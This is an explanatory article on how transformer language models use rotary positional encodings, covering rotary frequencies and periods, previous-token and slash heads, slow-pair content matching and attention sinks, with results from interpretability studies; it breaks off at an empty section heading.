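# How Language Models Use Rotary Positional Encodings over Long Ranges

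## How does rotary encoding tell a model where tokens are?

Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) gives a language model information about the order of its input. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. RoPE rotates some of these vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position, so when the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles reflects the distance between them. Jianlin Su and five co-authors introduced the method in 2021. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) describes it as the dominant approach in many frontier models and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as examples. Some developers do not publish their designs, and Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*,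 found no public information on the position encoding of GPT-4 or Qwen3.8-Max.

### Attention without positions

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers, most of which contain multiple attention heads. A head moves information from one token to another. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query works like a search term and the key like a label to compare with it. The value is the content that the head copies when the two match.

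To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each candidate token's key, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. It is called the attention score, or "logit" in many papers. Models also divide it by the square root of the head's width, a constant that the formulas below leave out. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that all weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the candidates' values. In most language models, a causal mask limits the candidates to the token itself and the tokens before it, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it.

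A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. When it has nothing to retrieve, it typically places most of its weight on one uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first in the sequence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a model with 15 billion parameters gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. Developers have tried giving heads a separate, learned sink for unused weight. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial in which the learned sink replaced the first token as the main sink in some heads but not in others.

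This procedure doesn't use token positions. Li shows that without a mask, shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way. Attention with no explicit positional encoding is called NoPE, and its scores depend only on content. A NoPE language model still gets some information about order from the causal mask, because each token can't attend to later ones, but the mask gives no direct measure of distance.

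Earlier models encoded position by adding a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. GPT-2 learned one vector for each position up to a fixed maximum, so it had none for later positions. The original 2017 transformer computed its position vectors from sines and cosines, which have values at any position. In both designs, the attention heads receive the sum of position and content, and the model has to learn to recover the distance between two tokens from these sums.

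### Why rotation gives relative distance

Su wanted a method that handles each token separately, as the added vectors do, but whose scores depend on relative distance. The blog post *Transformer Upgrade Path* (Su, 2021) sets this up as an equation whose solution is an operation that transforms a query and a key according to their positions, so that the dot product of the results depends only on the original query, the original key and the difference between the positions. For vectors with two coordinates, a rotation solves the equation. A month later, *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presented the method and a transformer that used it.

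The argument needs only school trigonometry. Take two coordinates of a query and picture them as an arrow in the plane, with length |q| and direction α. The same two coordinates of a key form another arrow, with length |k| and direction β. The dot product of the two arrows is

|q| |k| cos(α − β).

Now let the query's token stand at position p and the key's token at position n. Rotate the query by the angle pω and the key by the angle nω, where ω is a fixed speed in radians per token. The lengths stay the same and the directions become α + pω and β + nω, so the dot product becomes

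|q| |k| cos((p − n)ω + α − β).

The two positions now appear only through their difference, m = p − n. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post that brought the method to many English-speaking researchers, explains that if both tokens shift by the same number of places, both arrows turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them does not change.

A real head has more than two coordinates. RoPE divides them into pairs, and each of these rotary pairs turns at its own speed, its frequency. A head of width d has d/2 rotary pairs, numbered from j = 0. The dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their parts, so the full attention score at distance m is

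score(m) = Σⱼ Aⱼ cos(ωⱼm + φⱼ), with Aⱼ = |qⱼ| |kⱼ| and φⱼ = αⱼ − βⱼ.

*TriAttention* (2026) writes the score in this form, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues arrive at an equivalent one. Each rotary pair contributes a wave to the score. The contents of the two tokens set the wave's amplitude Aⱼ, which is how strongly the pair can affect the score, and its phase φⱼ, which shifts the distances at which the wave peaks. The designer fixes the frequency ωⱼ before training. For example, a pair that turns 1 radian per token and has phase zero contributes its full amplitude at distance 0, about −0.99 of it at distance 3 and about +0.96 at distance 6. With a phase of −2 radians, the same pair peaks at distance 2 instead.

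RoPE does not rotate the values. Li points out that position therefore affects how much a head reads from each token but not the content it copies. A key's rotation depends only on its own position, so a model generating text can store each rotated key once and reuse it for every later token.

### Frequencies and periods

The frequencies follow the formula

ωⱼ = b^(−2j/d),

where b is a constant known as the base. Su set it to 10,000, taking the whole formula over from the sines and cosines of the original transformer. Su's post also mentions an attempt to let the model learn the frequencies, starting from these values. They hardly moved in training, and Su fixed them. The post gives a further reason for the choice, that it makes scores tend to fade with distance, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, dispute.

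The exponent is negative, so pairs with a higher index have a lower frequency. This causes some confusion, because the "higher dimensions" of RoPE in papers are usually the low-frequency pairs.

The period of a pair, 2π/ωⱼ, is the number of tokens over which the pair makes one full rotation. The table lists periods for a head of width 128, which has 64 rotary pairs, with the original base and the larger base of 500,000.

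| Pair j | Frequency, base 10,000 (radians per token) | Period (tokens) | Frequency, base 500,000 (radians per token) | Period (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.038 | 167 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 0.0014 | 4,443 |
| 45 | 0.0015 | 4,080 | 0.000098 | about 63,900 |
| 46 | 0.0013 | 4,712 | 0.000080 | about 78,400 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | about 54,400 | 0.0000025 | about 2.56 million |

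With base 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest needs more than 54,000. A pair completes a full turn in training only if its period fits within the training length, the longest sequence the model processed in training. For LLaMA 2, that length was 4,096 tokens, so pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one turn and the remaining 18 do not. Pair 45 just fits, with a period of 4,080 tokens. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, derive the same boundary but count single coordinates, so they separate the first 92 dimensions from the last 36.

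Those 18 pairs have partial-cycle frequencies, meaning that their periods are longer than the training length. The slowest pair turns only about 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. A longer input rotates it to relative angles that never occurred in training, whereas the fast pairs have been through every angle hundreds of times. Liu and colleagues attribute such models' failure on longer inputs to this difference.

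Newer models mostly use larger bases. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a base of 500,000, chosen to support longer contexts. Its smallest model has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads, so each head has a width of 128. A larger base leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows all the others, the slowest ones most, so more pairs complete only part of a circle at a given training length. With a base of 500,000 and 4,096 tokens, only pairs 0 to 31 complete a circle, and the other half of the head's pairs do not. Training on 32,768 tokens reduces the number of incomplete pairs to 22. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, at that length, the fastest pair completes over 5,215 circles and the slowest about one hundredth of one.

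A designer can also set some frequencies to zero, so that those pairs do not rotate. *AdaRoPE* (2026) notes that NoPE is the special case of RoPE in which every frequency is zero, and that setting only some to zero gives what the literature calls partial RoPE. Several recent models use a related split. According to Li's survey, GLM-5 has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates per head, while Kimi K3 uses no rotation and relies on recurrent layers for token order.

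### Three measures of long-context performance

Studies of RoPE over long inputs mostly report one of three measures, and they do not always agree.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens. EleutherAI compared position encodings in small models trained on the same web text. Perplexity was 16.59 with learned position vectors, 16.46 with the relative scheme from T5, an earlier model, and 15.78 with RoPE. On long inputs, a model can lose track of distant text and still have low perplexity, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens.

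A needle-in-a-haystack test directly checks whether a model can retrieve distant text. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated document (the haystack), then asks the model for it at the end. In a common version, the needle assigns a "magic number" to a word and the model must give the number. Repeating the test at different document lengths and needle depths gives a grid that shows where retrieval fails. In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both perplexity and needle retrieval on LLaMA 2 with rotations slowed to accommodate longer inputs (position interpolation and its relatives). Judged by perplexity, one variant handled 128,000 tokens, about 32 times its original training length. On the needle test, all the variants did better than unmodified RoPE, but they failed more often as documents grew, and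 at the longest lengths they missed almost every needle.

Passing the needle test is in turn a modest achievement, since it asks for one fact whose wording closely matches the question. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a harder benchmark of 13 synthetic tasks in four groups:

- retrieval, with several needles at once or with decoys that resemble the right one;
- variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments scattered through the text (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) and lists every variable with a given value;
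- aggregation, where it finds the most frequent words in a long list;
- question answering, with the relevant paragraph placed among irrelevant ones.

Each task runs at six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per length. Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score stays above that of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes models comparable. All 17 models they tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all were close to perfect on the plain needle test, yet only about half stayed above the threshold at 32,000. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones, though the benchmark is still widely used. A low RULER score shows that a model handles long input badly, but not whether the positional encoding is the cause.

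### Position and content in the same angle

Attention heads sometimes need to find the previous token, whatever it is, and sometimes a name that appeared thirty pages earlier, regardless of its exact distance. RoPE uses the same formula for both cases, with the positional term ωⱼm and the content term φⱼ inside the same cosine. Changing φⱼ can therefore have the same effect on a pair's contribution to the score as moving the key. In the fastest pair, a change of 1 radian is equivalent to moving the key by one token. In the slowest pair of the base-10,000 head, a change of 0.1 radians is equivalent to moving it by about 870 tokens.

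Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe this as an entanglement of "what" and "where", and they devised a task to expose it. The model receives a string of letters, one letter from the string and an offset, and must name the letter at that offset from the given one. A small transformer with RoPE got 11% right. The same transformer got 95% with their own encoding, in which content sets the amplitudes but not the phases. The difference was much smaller on ordinary web text, where perplexity fell from 15.85 to 15.45 in their largest model, which has 774 million parameters. The entanglement is evidently a serious handicap for some operations, but predicting ordinary text seems to require them rarely, or else models of this size can compensate.

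The pairs in a head rotate at a range of frequencies, which suit them to different tasks. The slowest pair in the base-10,000 head turns so little that a perfectly aligned query and key still keep 89% of their contribution when they are 4,096 tokens apart. This makes the pair well suited to matching content at a distance, but moving a key by one token changes its contribution by about a ten-thousandth of its amplitude at most, which is too little to separate neighbouring tokens. The fastest pair turns enough to separate neighbours easily, but this also means that two perfectly matched tokens raise the score at one distance and lower it three tokens further on. Wu and colleagues stress that matching content and tracking position depend on the same set of rotations, so a head that puts more weight on its fast pairs gains precision about position but becomes less stable in its preferences between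 tokens. The formula does not determine how a head divides its amplitude among the pairs, so this has to be found by examining trained models.

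## How do heads pick out a token by its position?

To find a token at a fixed distance, a head needs a score that peaks at that distance and is lower everywhere else. Heads that select tokens by position rely on the fact that rotation makes scores fade with distance only under certain conditions. Su and colleagues, who invented RoPE, emphasised a general fading of scores as tokens move apart. They listed this "long-term decay" among the method's useful properties, because distant tokens should have less to do with each other. Later papers repeated the claim, and *Beyond Real* (2025) still includes it among RoPE's key properties.

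### Do scores fade with distance?

In the original proof, Su and colleagues rearrange the sum over rotary pairs to show that the size of the score can't exceed the product of two factors. One factor depends on the contents of the query and key, and the other depends only on the frequencies and the distance. In their plot, the second factor falls over the first 250 tokens. The score doesn't have to fall with this bound, since it can start far below the bound and rise. *CoCA* (2023) also infers a falling score from a falling bound, and derives a tighter bound for queries and keys that start out aligned in every pair.

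Aligned vectors do produce decay. If all 64 pairs in the head of width 128 with base 10,000 have the same amplitude and a phase of zero, every wave is at its peak at distance 0. As the distance grows, the fast waves fall out of step first and the slower ones follow, so the score drops to about 48% of its maximum at 100 tokens and 16% at 1,000. Reversing the direction of every key starts all the waves at their lowest point. The score then rises with distance, from −100% to about −48% at 100 tokens and −16% at 1,000, so the head would attend more to distant tokens than to near ones.

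Barbero and colleagues prove two results against the general claim. The first is that for any query and any distance r, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. They construct this key by turning each of its pairs ahead of the query's matching pair by the angle that pair covers in r tokens, so the waves all peak together at distance r. No other distance can tie, because with the standard frequencies a pair never completes a whole number of turns in a whole number of tokens.

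The second result is that if every coordinate of the query and key is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), the expected score is zero at every distance. Rotating such a key gives another random vector with the same distribution, so distance doesn't affect the typical size of the scores either. Trained queries and keys are not random, so we can learn little about real heads from this result. But it does show that rotation alone doesn't cause decay, which also requires some alignment between queries and keys.

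Work on position bias mostly supports this more limited view. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that when a head relies on slow pairs, its attention can decay with distance, but much more weakly than under a mask that explicitly penalises distance. Over several layers, the causal mask counteracts this decay by increasing the influence of early tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that RoPE can favour some positions over others without favouring recent or early ones in particular. *HoPE* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in trained models decays locally but forms a U-shape over the whole input. Nearby tokens often receive more attention, but the rotation does not guarantee it.

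### Building a previous-token head

Suppose a head should always attend to the token immediately before the current one, whatever it is. Since content should not matter, give every token the same query and the same key, so that only distance can change the score. In the fastest pair, which turns 1 radian per token, point the key 1 radian ahead of the query. The phase is then −1, and the score at distance m is

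score(m) = A cos(m − 1).

At m = 1, the query has turned 1 radian further than the key, which cancels the key's initial 1-radian lead, and the score reaches its maximum of A. The current token (m = 0) and the token two places back both score 0.54A. But the score repeats about every 6.3 tokens, so the token seven places back scores 0.96A. The token 45 places back scores 0.9998A, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. With one pair, the head can distinguish the previous token from its neighbours but not from some tokens further away.

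A second pair breaks these near-ties. The next pair in the head turns 0.866 radians per token, so its key should point 0.866 radians ahead. The score becomes

score(m) = A cos(m − 1) + A cos(0.866(m − 1)).

Both waves peak at m = 1, but they repeat at different intervals. At m = 7, the second wave is at only 0.46 of its peak, which lowers the total. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum, and its last column adds a third pair, built in the same way, at 0.75 radians per token.

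| Distance m | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

With two pairs, a strong false match remains at distance 45, and adding the third mostly removes it. However, each slower pair also brings the scores of the immediate neighbours closer to the peak, as the top row shows. The fastest pairs are therefore best at separating neighbours, while somewhat slower ones suppress false matches further away.

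A slow pair needs a very large amplitude to separate neighbouring tokens. For the previous token to get 100 times the attention weight of the current one, its score must be higher by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The fastest pair can produce this difference alone with an amplitude of about 10. A pair that turns 0.01 radians per token would need an amplitude of about 92,000.

Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed input length, making the queries and keys in this construction longer brings the attention weight on the chosen token as close to 1 as desired. In practice, the vectors do not have to be very long. In one such head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, no pair has an average length above 10, and the head reliably selects the right token.

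A NoPE head can't do the same, which can be proved with a three-token input: a start marker followed by the same word twice. In the first layer, the two copies have identical vectors and therefore identical keys. A previous-token head at the third position should put nearly all its weight on the second token. Without rotation, though, the second and third tokens have the same score, so each gets less than half the weight. RoPE avoids the tie because it rotates the two keys by different angles.

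This proof applies only to a single head. In a deeper layer, the two copies may have different vectors, because earlier layers can use the causal mask to add information about position. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a whole NoPE transformer can in principle recover positions this way, though they question how practical the construction is. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves a related limit, that heads that select tokens purely by content cannot do some positional tasks.

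### Positional heads in trained models

Gemma 7B has positional heads in its first layer, where no earlier layer could have supplied the position. Barbero and colleagues found them by measuring the average length of each rotary pair in the queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations. Two of the layer's 16 heads, 5 and 8, had unusually long vectors in the fast pairs, whereas most of the length across the whole model is in the slow pairs. Head 8 is a previous-token head. Head 5 is a diagonal head, in which each token attends to itself, so the weights form a diagonal line in a grid of queries against keys. The last layer has a diagonal head that also relies on the fastest pairs.

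To test whether these heads resemble the construction, Barbero and colleagues compared each score with the largest value possible given the lengths of the query and key. A score reaches this limit only if the vectors align perfectly after rotation. In the examples they print, the diagonal head in the first layer mostly reaches 70% to 80% of the limit, and the one in the last layer reaches 80% to 90%. The previous-token head reaches only 18% to 45%. They expected it to fall further short because it has to learn a different angle for every pair, whereas a diagonal head only needs its queries and keys to match. The evidence that Gemma learned their exact construction is therefore good for the diagonal heads but weaker for the previous-token head. Partial alignment is still enough for that head to work, since in every example the previous token scores at least 10 points higher than the current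 one, which gives it more than 20,000 times the weight after the softmax.

The angles in another model fit the construction more directly. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, compared the average query and key in each rotated pair of Phi-1, a small model with 16 such pairs per head. In the fastest pair, the heads with the longest vectors have an angle of about 1 radian between the average query and key. This angle makes the pair's contribution peak at distance 1, and Jonasson suggests that these heads select the previous token. One head that he examined in detail combines several slow and medium pairs to focus on the nearest few tokens. Another slow pair in that head, which he calls a rotary offset feature, lowers the scores of distant tokens where the other pairs' waves line up again.

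### Slash patterns

Previous-token and diagonal heads are examples of a more general pattern, in which a head attends mostly to tokens at one fixed distance, which forms a slanted line in the grid of weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such lines in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each and selected the heads that gave an average weight of at least 0.1 to tokens at some fixed distance. They left out the first four positions, which often act as attention sinks. In all three models, some heads met this threshold at distances below five.

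When Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with 6,000 random tokens, most of the selected heads kept more than half of their original weight at the chosen distance, and many had as much as before or more. The heads therefore do not depend on recognising particular words or phrases.

Cheng and colleagues identify two conditions that explain this. First, before rotation, the queries are nearly the same for every token, and so are the keys, as in the worked example. The amplitudes and phases therefore hardly change from token to token, so the score depends mainly on distance. The researchers measured how much of the variation in a head's queries or keys lies along a single direction. On average over the slash heads, this share was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower in other heads.

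The second condition is that fast and medium pairs produce the peak. Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies into three bands and stopped the rotation of six pairs in one band at a time. The slash pattern weakened most when they stopped fast pairs and mildly when they stopped medium pairs. Stopping slow pairs had the least effect. The test changes only about a tenth of the pairs at once, so it ranks the bands but does not show what a head could do without a whole band.

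The reason different words have nearly identical queries and keys is less clear. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the vectors of all tokens share a common direction, and the slash heads' query and key matrices mostly pick out that direction. This effect is strong in Gemma and moderate in Llama. Qwen2.5 also adds a fixed bias vector to each query and key, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the similarity to unusually large biases. But they describe the measured biases as much smaller than the part of each query and key that depends on the token, which contradicts this explanation.

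Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a slash head under these conditions. They study a two-layer transformer trained to predict the label of a new input from earlier pairs of inputs and labels. The proof assumes that all tokens share a common component and that the cosines of the relevant frequencies add up to something close to a pulse, high at one distance and flat elsewhere. Gradient descent then leads the first layer to attend almost entirely to the previous token, which adds information about each input to the representation of the label that follows it. The second layer uses this information to find inputs that match the new one. The proof relies heavily on its assumptions, because a sum of waves that already forms a pulse only needs to be shifted to the required distance. However, they found that the most active frequencies in the three real models add up to a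 similar shape.

Stronger evidence that a model uses the rotation comes from removing part of it. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, split each rotary pair's wave into two parts:

A cos(ωm + φ) = A cos φ cos(ωm) − A sin φ sin(ωm).

The first part is the same whether a token is m places before or after the query, while the second changes sign and so encodes the direction. Li removed this second part from one head at a time in two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B, then measured how well each model continued a repeated random sequence. Models often do this by induction, in which a previous-token head records which token preceded each token, and a later head uses that record to find where the current token appeared earlier.

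In all three models, the loss on the repeated sequence rose most after a removal in one of the two strongest previous-token heads. It rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. Li also plotted the Pythia-410m head's scores by distance and found that the removal flattened the peak at the previous token. Removals in most other heads, including several other previous-token heads, hardly changed the loss, perhaps because the model has more than one head that can attend to the previous token.

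A trained model may depend on the directional part of the rotation, but models can learn to do without it. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that suppressed this part from the start. They still learned previous-token heads, though they took about 1.4 times as long to learn the task. These heads had to give the previous and next tokens the same score, but the causal mask hides the next token, so they could still select the previous one.

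### What remains unexplained

Some slash patterns appear at distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Cheng and colleagues found them in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, including a line at distance 1,934 in one Qwen head. To detect these lines, they had to lower the attention threshold from 0.1 to 0.001, which is only a few times what each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The lines persist on random tokens, so they are not responses to the text. They might be useful, or they might be side peaks where several waves realign, like the one at distance 45 in the worked example.

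The purpose of the diagonal heads is also unknown. A transformer already adds each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps its own information without attending to itself. A diagonal head can still transform that information before adding it back, but it doesn't bring in information from other tokens, which is the usual purpose of attention. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be a training "bug". They found a diagonal head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B as well, so it is probably not an accident of one training run.

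## How do heads match content when every key is rotated?

Unlike a positional head, a head that looks for a name or a fact needs a score that hardly changes with distance, because the matching token may be ten or ten thousand tokens back. RoPE rotates every key, so position always has some effect on the score, but the head can reduce that effect by concentrating the amplitude of its queries and keys in the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly.

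### How far the slowest pair drifts

With base 10,000 and a head of width 128, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions still contributes 89% of its maximum to the attention score when a perfectly matched query and key are 4,096 tokens apart. The table gives this percentage for longer distances and for the larger base.

| Base | Distance (tokens) | Relative rotation (radians) | Share of the match that remains |
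|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,192 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 131,072 | 15.1 | −0.84 |
| 500,000 | 8,192 | 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| 500,000 | 131,072 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

With base 10,000, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions makes about 2.4 turns over a distance of 131,072 tokens. It then points almost the opposite way, so a perfect match in that pair lowers the attention score.

After a pair rotates by a quarter turn, a content match starts to lower the key's attention score. The slowest pair rotates that far after about 13,600 tokens with base 10,000 and about 640,000 with base 500,000. The larger base also gives a head more pairs for matching content. Over 8,192 tokens, 22 of the 64 pairs stay within a quarter turn with base 500,000, compared with four with base 10,000. Barbero and colleagues believe this is why a larger base helped Llama 3 with long inputs.

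### Where trained models put their amplitude

Barbero and colleagues found Gemma 7B's positional heads by measuring pair lengths, and the same measurements show where the other heads' scores could come from. Each of Gemma's heads has 256 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In every layer, the slowest pairs were much longer on average than the rest, although the first and last layers also made some use of the fast ones. Within single heads, the length was often concentrated in narrow bands of one or a few slow pairs. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers replaced the Shakespeare quotations with Italian, Chinese, Python code or arithmetic.

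RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, and they have no such bands, which suggests that rotation causes them. Llama 3.1 8B has the same pattern. Its bands begin at about pair 40 of 64, which turns roughly 0.0003 radians per token, while Gemma's begin at a pair that turns about 0.0006 radians per token. These speeds are fairly close, even though Llama's base is 50 times larger.

A pair with long vectors may still contribute little to the attention score if the query and key are at right angles. In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sampled queries and keys in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and recorded the five pairs that contributed most to each score. In most heads these were slowly rotating pairs, both in the original models and in versions extended to 64,000 tokens.

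Hong and colleagues also found that in some heads, slower pairs dominated the scores of more distant tokens. They call these heads "Positional Heads", meaning that they handle long-range information, not that they ignore content. Unlike Barbero, they interpret the slow pairs as encoding long distances.

To test whether these heads matter, the researchers silenced the 10% with the strongest relationship between distance and speed. In a model extended with Self-Extend, this lowered the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, from 40 to 6 for inputs above 8,000 tokens, while silencing a random 10% lowered it only to 32. The heads mattered much less in a model extended with another method, CLEX, which scored 28 when intact, 24 with these heads silenced, and 30 with a random 10% silenced.

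### A slow pair that marks the first token

The slow band that Barbero and colleagues examined most closely is in a head they call an apostrophe head. This head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token, a marker that Gemma places before every text. In "I'm", for example, the "m" attends to the apostrophe. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the first token about 2, and other tokens between about 0 and −12. After the softmax, the apostrophe has about 150 times the weight of the first token. The fastest pairs let the head pick out the previous position, while the slow band makes the first token the default.

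The band is a single pair that turns about 0.0002 radians per token. In this pair, all ordinary tokens have approximately the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and the same key, (11.2, −3.5). The first token's key is (−2.5, 1.3). Before rotation, the products of an ordinary query with the two kinds of key are

ordinary key: (−4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(−3.5) ≈ −85.5

first token's key: (−4.1)(−2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) ≈ +24.9.

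Dividing by 16, the square root of the head's width, leaves a difference of 6.9. That alone is enough to give the first token about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token.

The pair rotates by 1.64 radians over 8,000 tokens, roughly Gemma's context length. With this rotation, the dot products of the vectors above become about −106 for ordinary tokens and +21 for the first token, so the pair still separates the first token from the others. By the same calculation, the first token's contribution turns negative at a distance of about 11,300 tokens, and ordinary tokens start to contribute positively at about 12,100. Barbero and colleagues also expect the mechanism to fail on long enough inputs.

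Other models have similar arrangements. In one head of Phi-1, Jonasson plotted the keys of more than 800 tokens in the slow pair with the longest vectors. Only two tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, had keys with a positive dot product with the average query, and both were attention sinks. Across Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, over 90% of the unusually long keys were in pairs with partial-cycle frequencies, which make up about 30% of the pairs.

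*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Queries and ordinary keys form clusters on opposite sides of the origin, so their products are usually negative. The sink's key lies near the origin, so its product with any query is close to zero, which is higher than the negative products. Gemma's first token fits this description, since its key in the slow pair is about a quarter as long as an ordinary key.

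A slow pair keeps this signal stable, but the first token's own rotation does not seem to create the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position did not substantially weaken the sink in any of five models.

Gemma's band distinguishes the first token from the rest but not ordinary tokens from one another, because they all have nearly the same key. Matching names or facts requires keys that vary with content. In *What Rotary Position Embedding Can Tell Us*, Chen and Yan propose a way to identify pairs that could provide this variation. A pair's two coordinates come from two sets of learned weights. The pair's direction can vary freely with content if the two sets are at right angles, but if they are nearly parallel, the coordinates rise and fall together and the pair points along the same line whatever the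 token. Chen and Yan prove that pairs with nearly parallel weights favour particular distances and respond less to the input. They also found that fine-tuning mainly changes the pairs whose weights are nearly at right angles.

### Why a single rotating pair eventually fails

Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with only one rotating pair can't match content reliably at every distance. If the input is long enough, some arrangement of its tokens will prevent the head from putting nearly all its weight on the target token.

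The proof uses two facts. First, a token with more than half the attention weight must have the highest score, because the weights add up to 1. Second, because the pair never returns to exactly the same angle, it comes arbitrarily close to every angle over a long enough distance. Any key can therefore point towards the query or away from it, depending on its token's position.

Now assume the head has found the target. If the target's score is zero or negative, all the other scores are negative. Swapping tokens can then move one of the others to a distance where its score is positive, and so higher than the target's. If the target's score is positive, a swap can move the target to a distance where its score is negative. If it still has the highest score, a second swap gives another token a positive score. In both cases the target ends up with at most half the weight. A NoPE head avoids the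 problem because moving a token doesn't change its score.

The theorem covers only one frequency, but Barbero and colleagues argue that it is still informative because the bands in Gemma are often concentrated in a single pair. However, a real head adds up dozens of pairs, and the others may compensate when one pair's rotation lowers the score. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the input must be. With base 500,000, the slowest pair still raises the score of a perfectly matched key half a million tokens away. Barbero and colleagues still took the result as a reason to try leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, a variant they call p-RoPE.

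### Overwriting the largest entries

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what the strong slow bands do by overwriting them. They call a query or key coordinate a "massive value" if its size over the whole input is more than five times the average in its head. In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and several other models with RoPE, these coordinates cluster in the slow pairs, at similar places in different heads. The value vectors have no such clusters, and neither do the queries and keys of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, which do not use RoPE. The clusters look much the same before and after rotation, so they must develop during training.

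Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entries in a model's queries and keys with the mean while it processed the prompt, then let it generate an answer without further interference. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in per cent.

| Task | Source of the answer | Intact | Largest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passkey in up to 1,024 tokens | Prompt | 100 | 0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Prompt | 76.9 | 4.0 |
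| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | Prompt | 95.4 | 11.0 |
| Facts about cities | Weights | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about sports | Weights | 95.0 | 74.5 |
| Facts about art | Weights | 93.5 | 64.0 |

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same contrast. Replacing the smallest entries instead changed the scores by at most about three points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large entries matter much more for using knowledge in the prompt than for recalling knowledge stored in the weights.

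General damage to the model could explain part of this difference. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would give about 50%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Its output on this task also became very repetitive. Such damage may affect short factual questions less. The intervention might also have disabled attention sinks, if the overwritten entries included first-token channels like Gemma's. The experiment doesn't reveal much about long distances, because passkey retrieval already collapsed in prompts of at most 128 tokens.

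General damage is less likely to explain another of Jin and colleagues' results. They told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. On questions like this, intact Llama and Qwen models scored about 50%, and the damaged ones did clearly better. The false statement apparently influenced the damaged models less, so they relied on what they had learned in training. But they must still have been able to read the question, which is also part of the prompt.

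### How little distant retrieval needs the fast pairs

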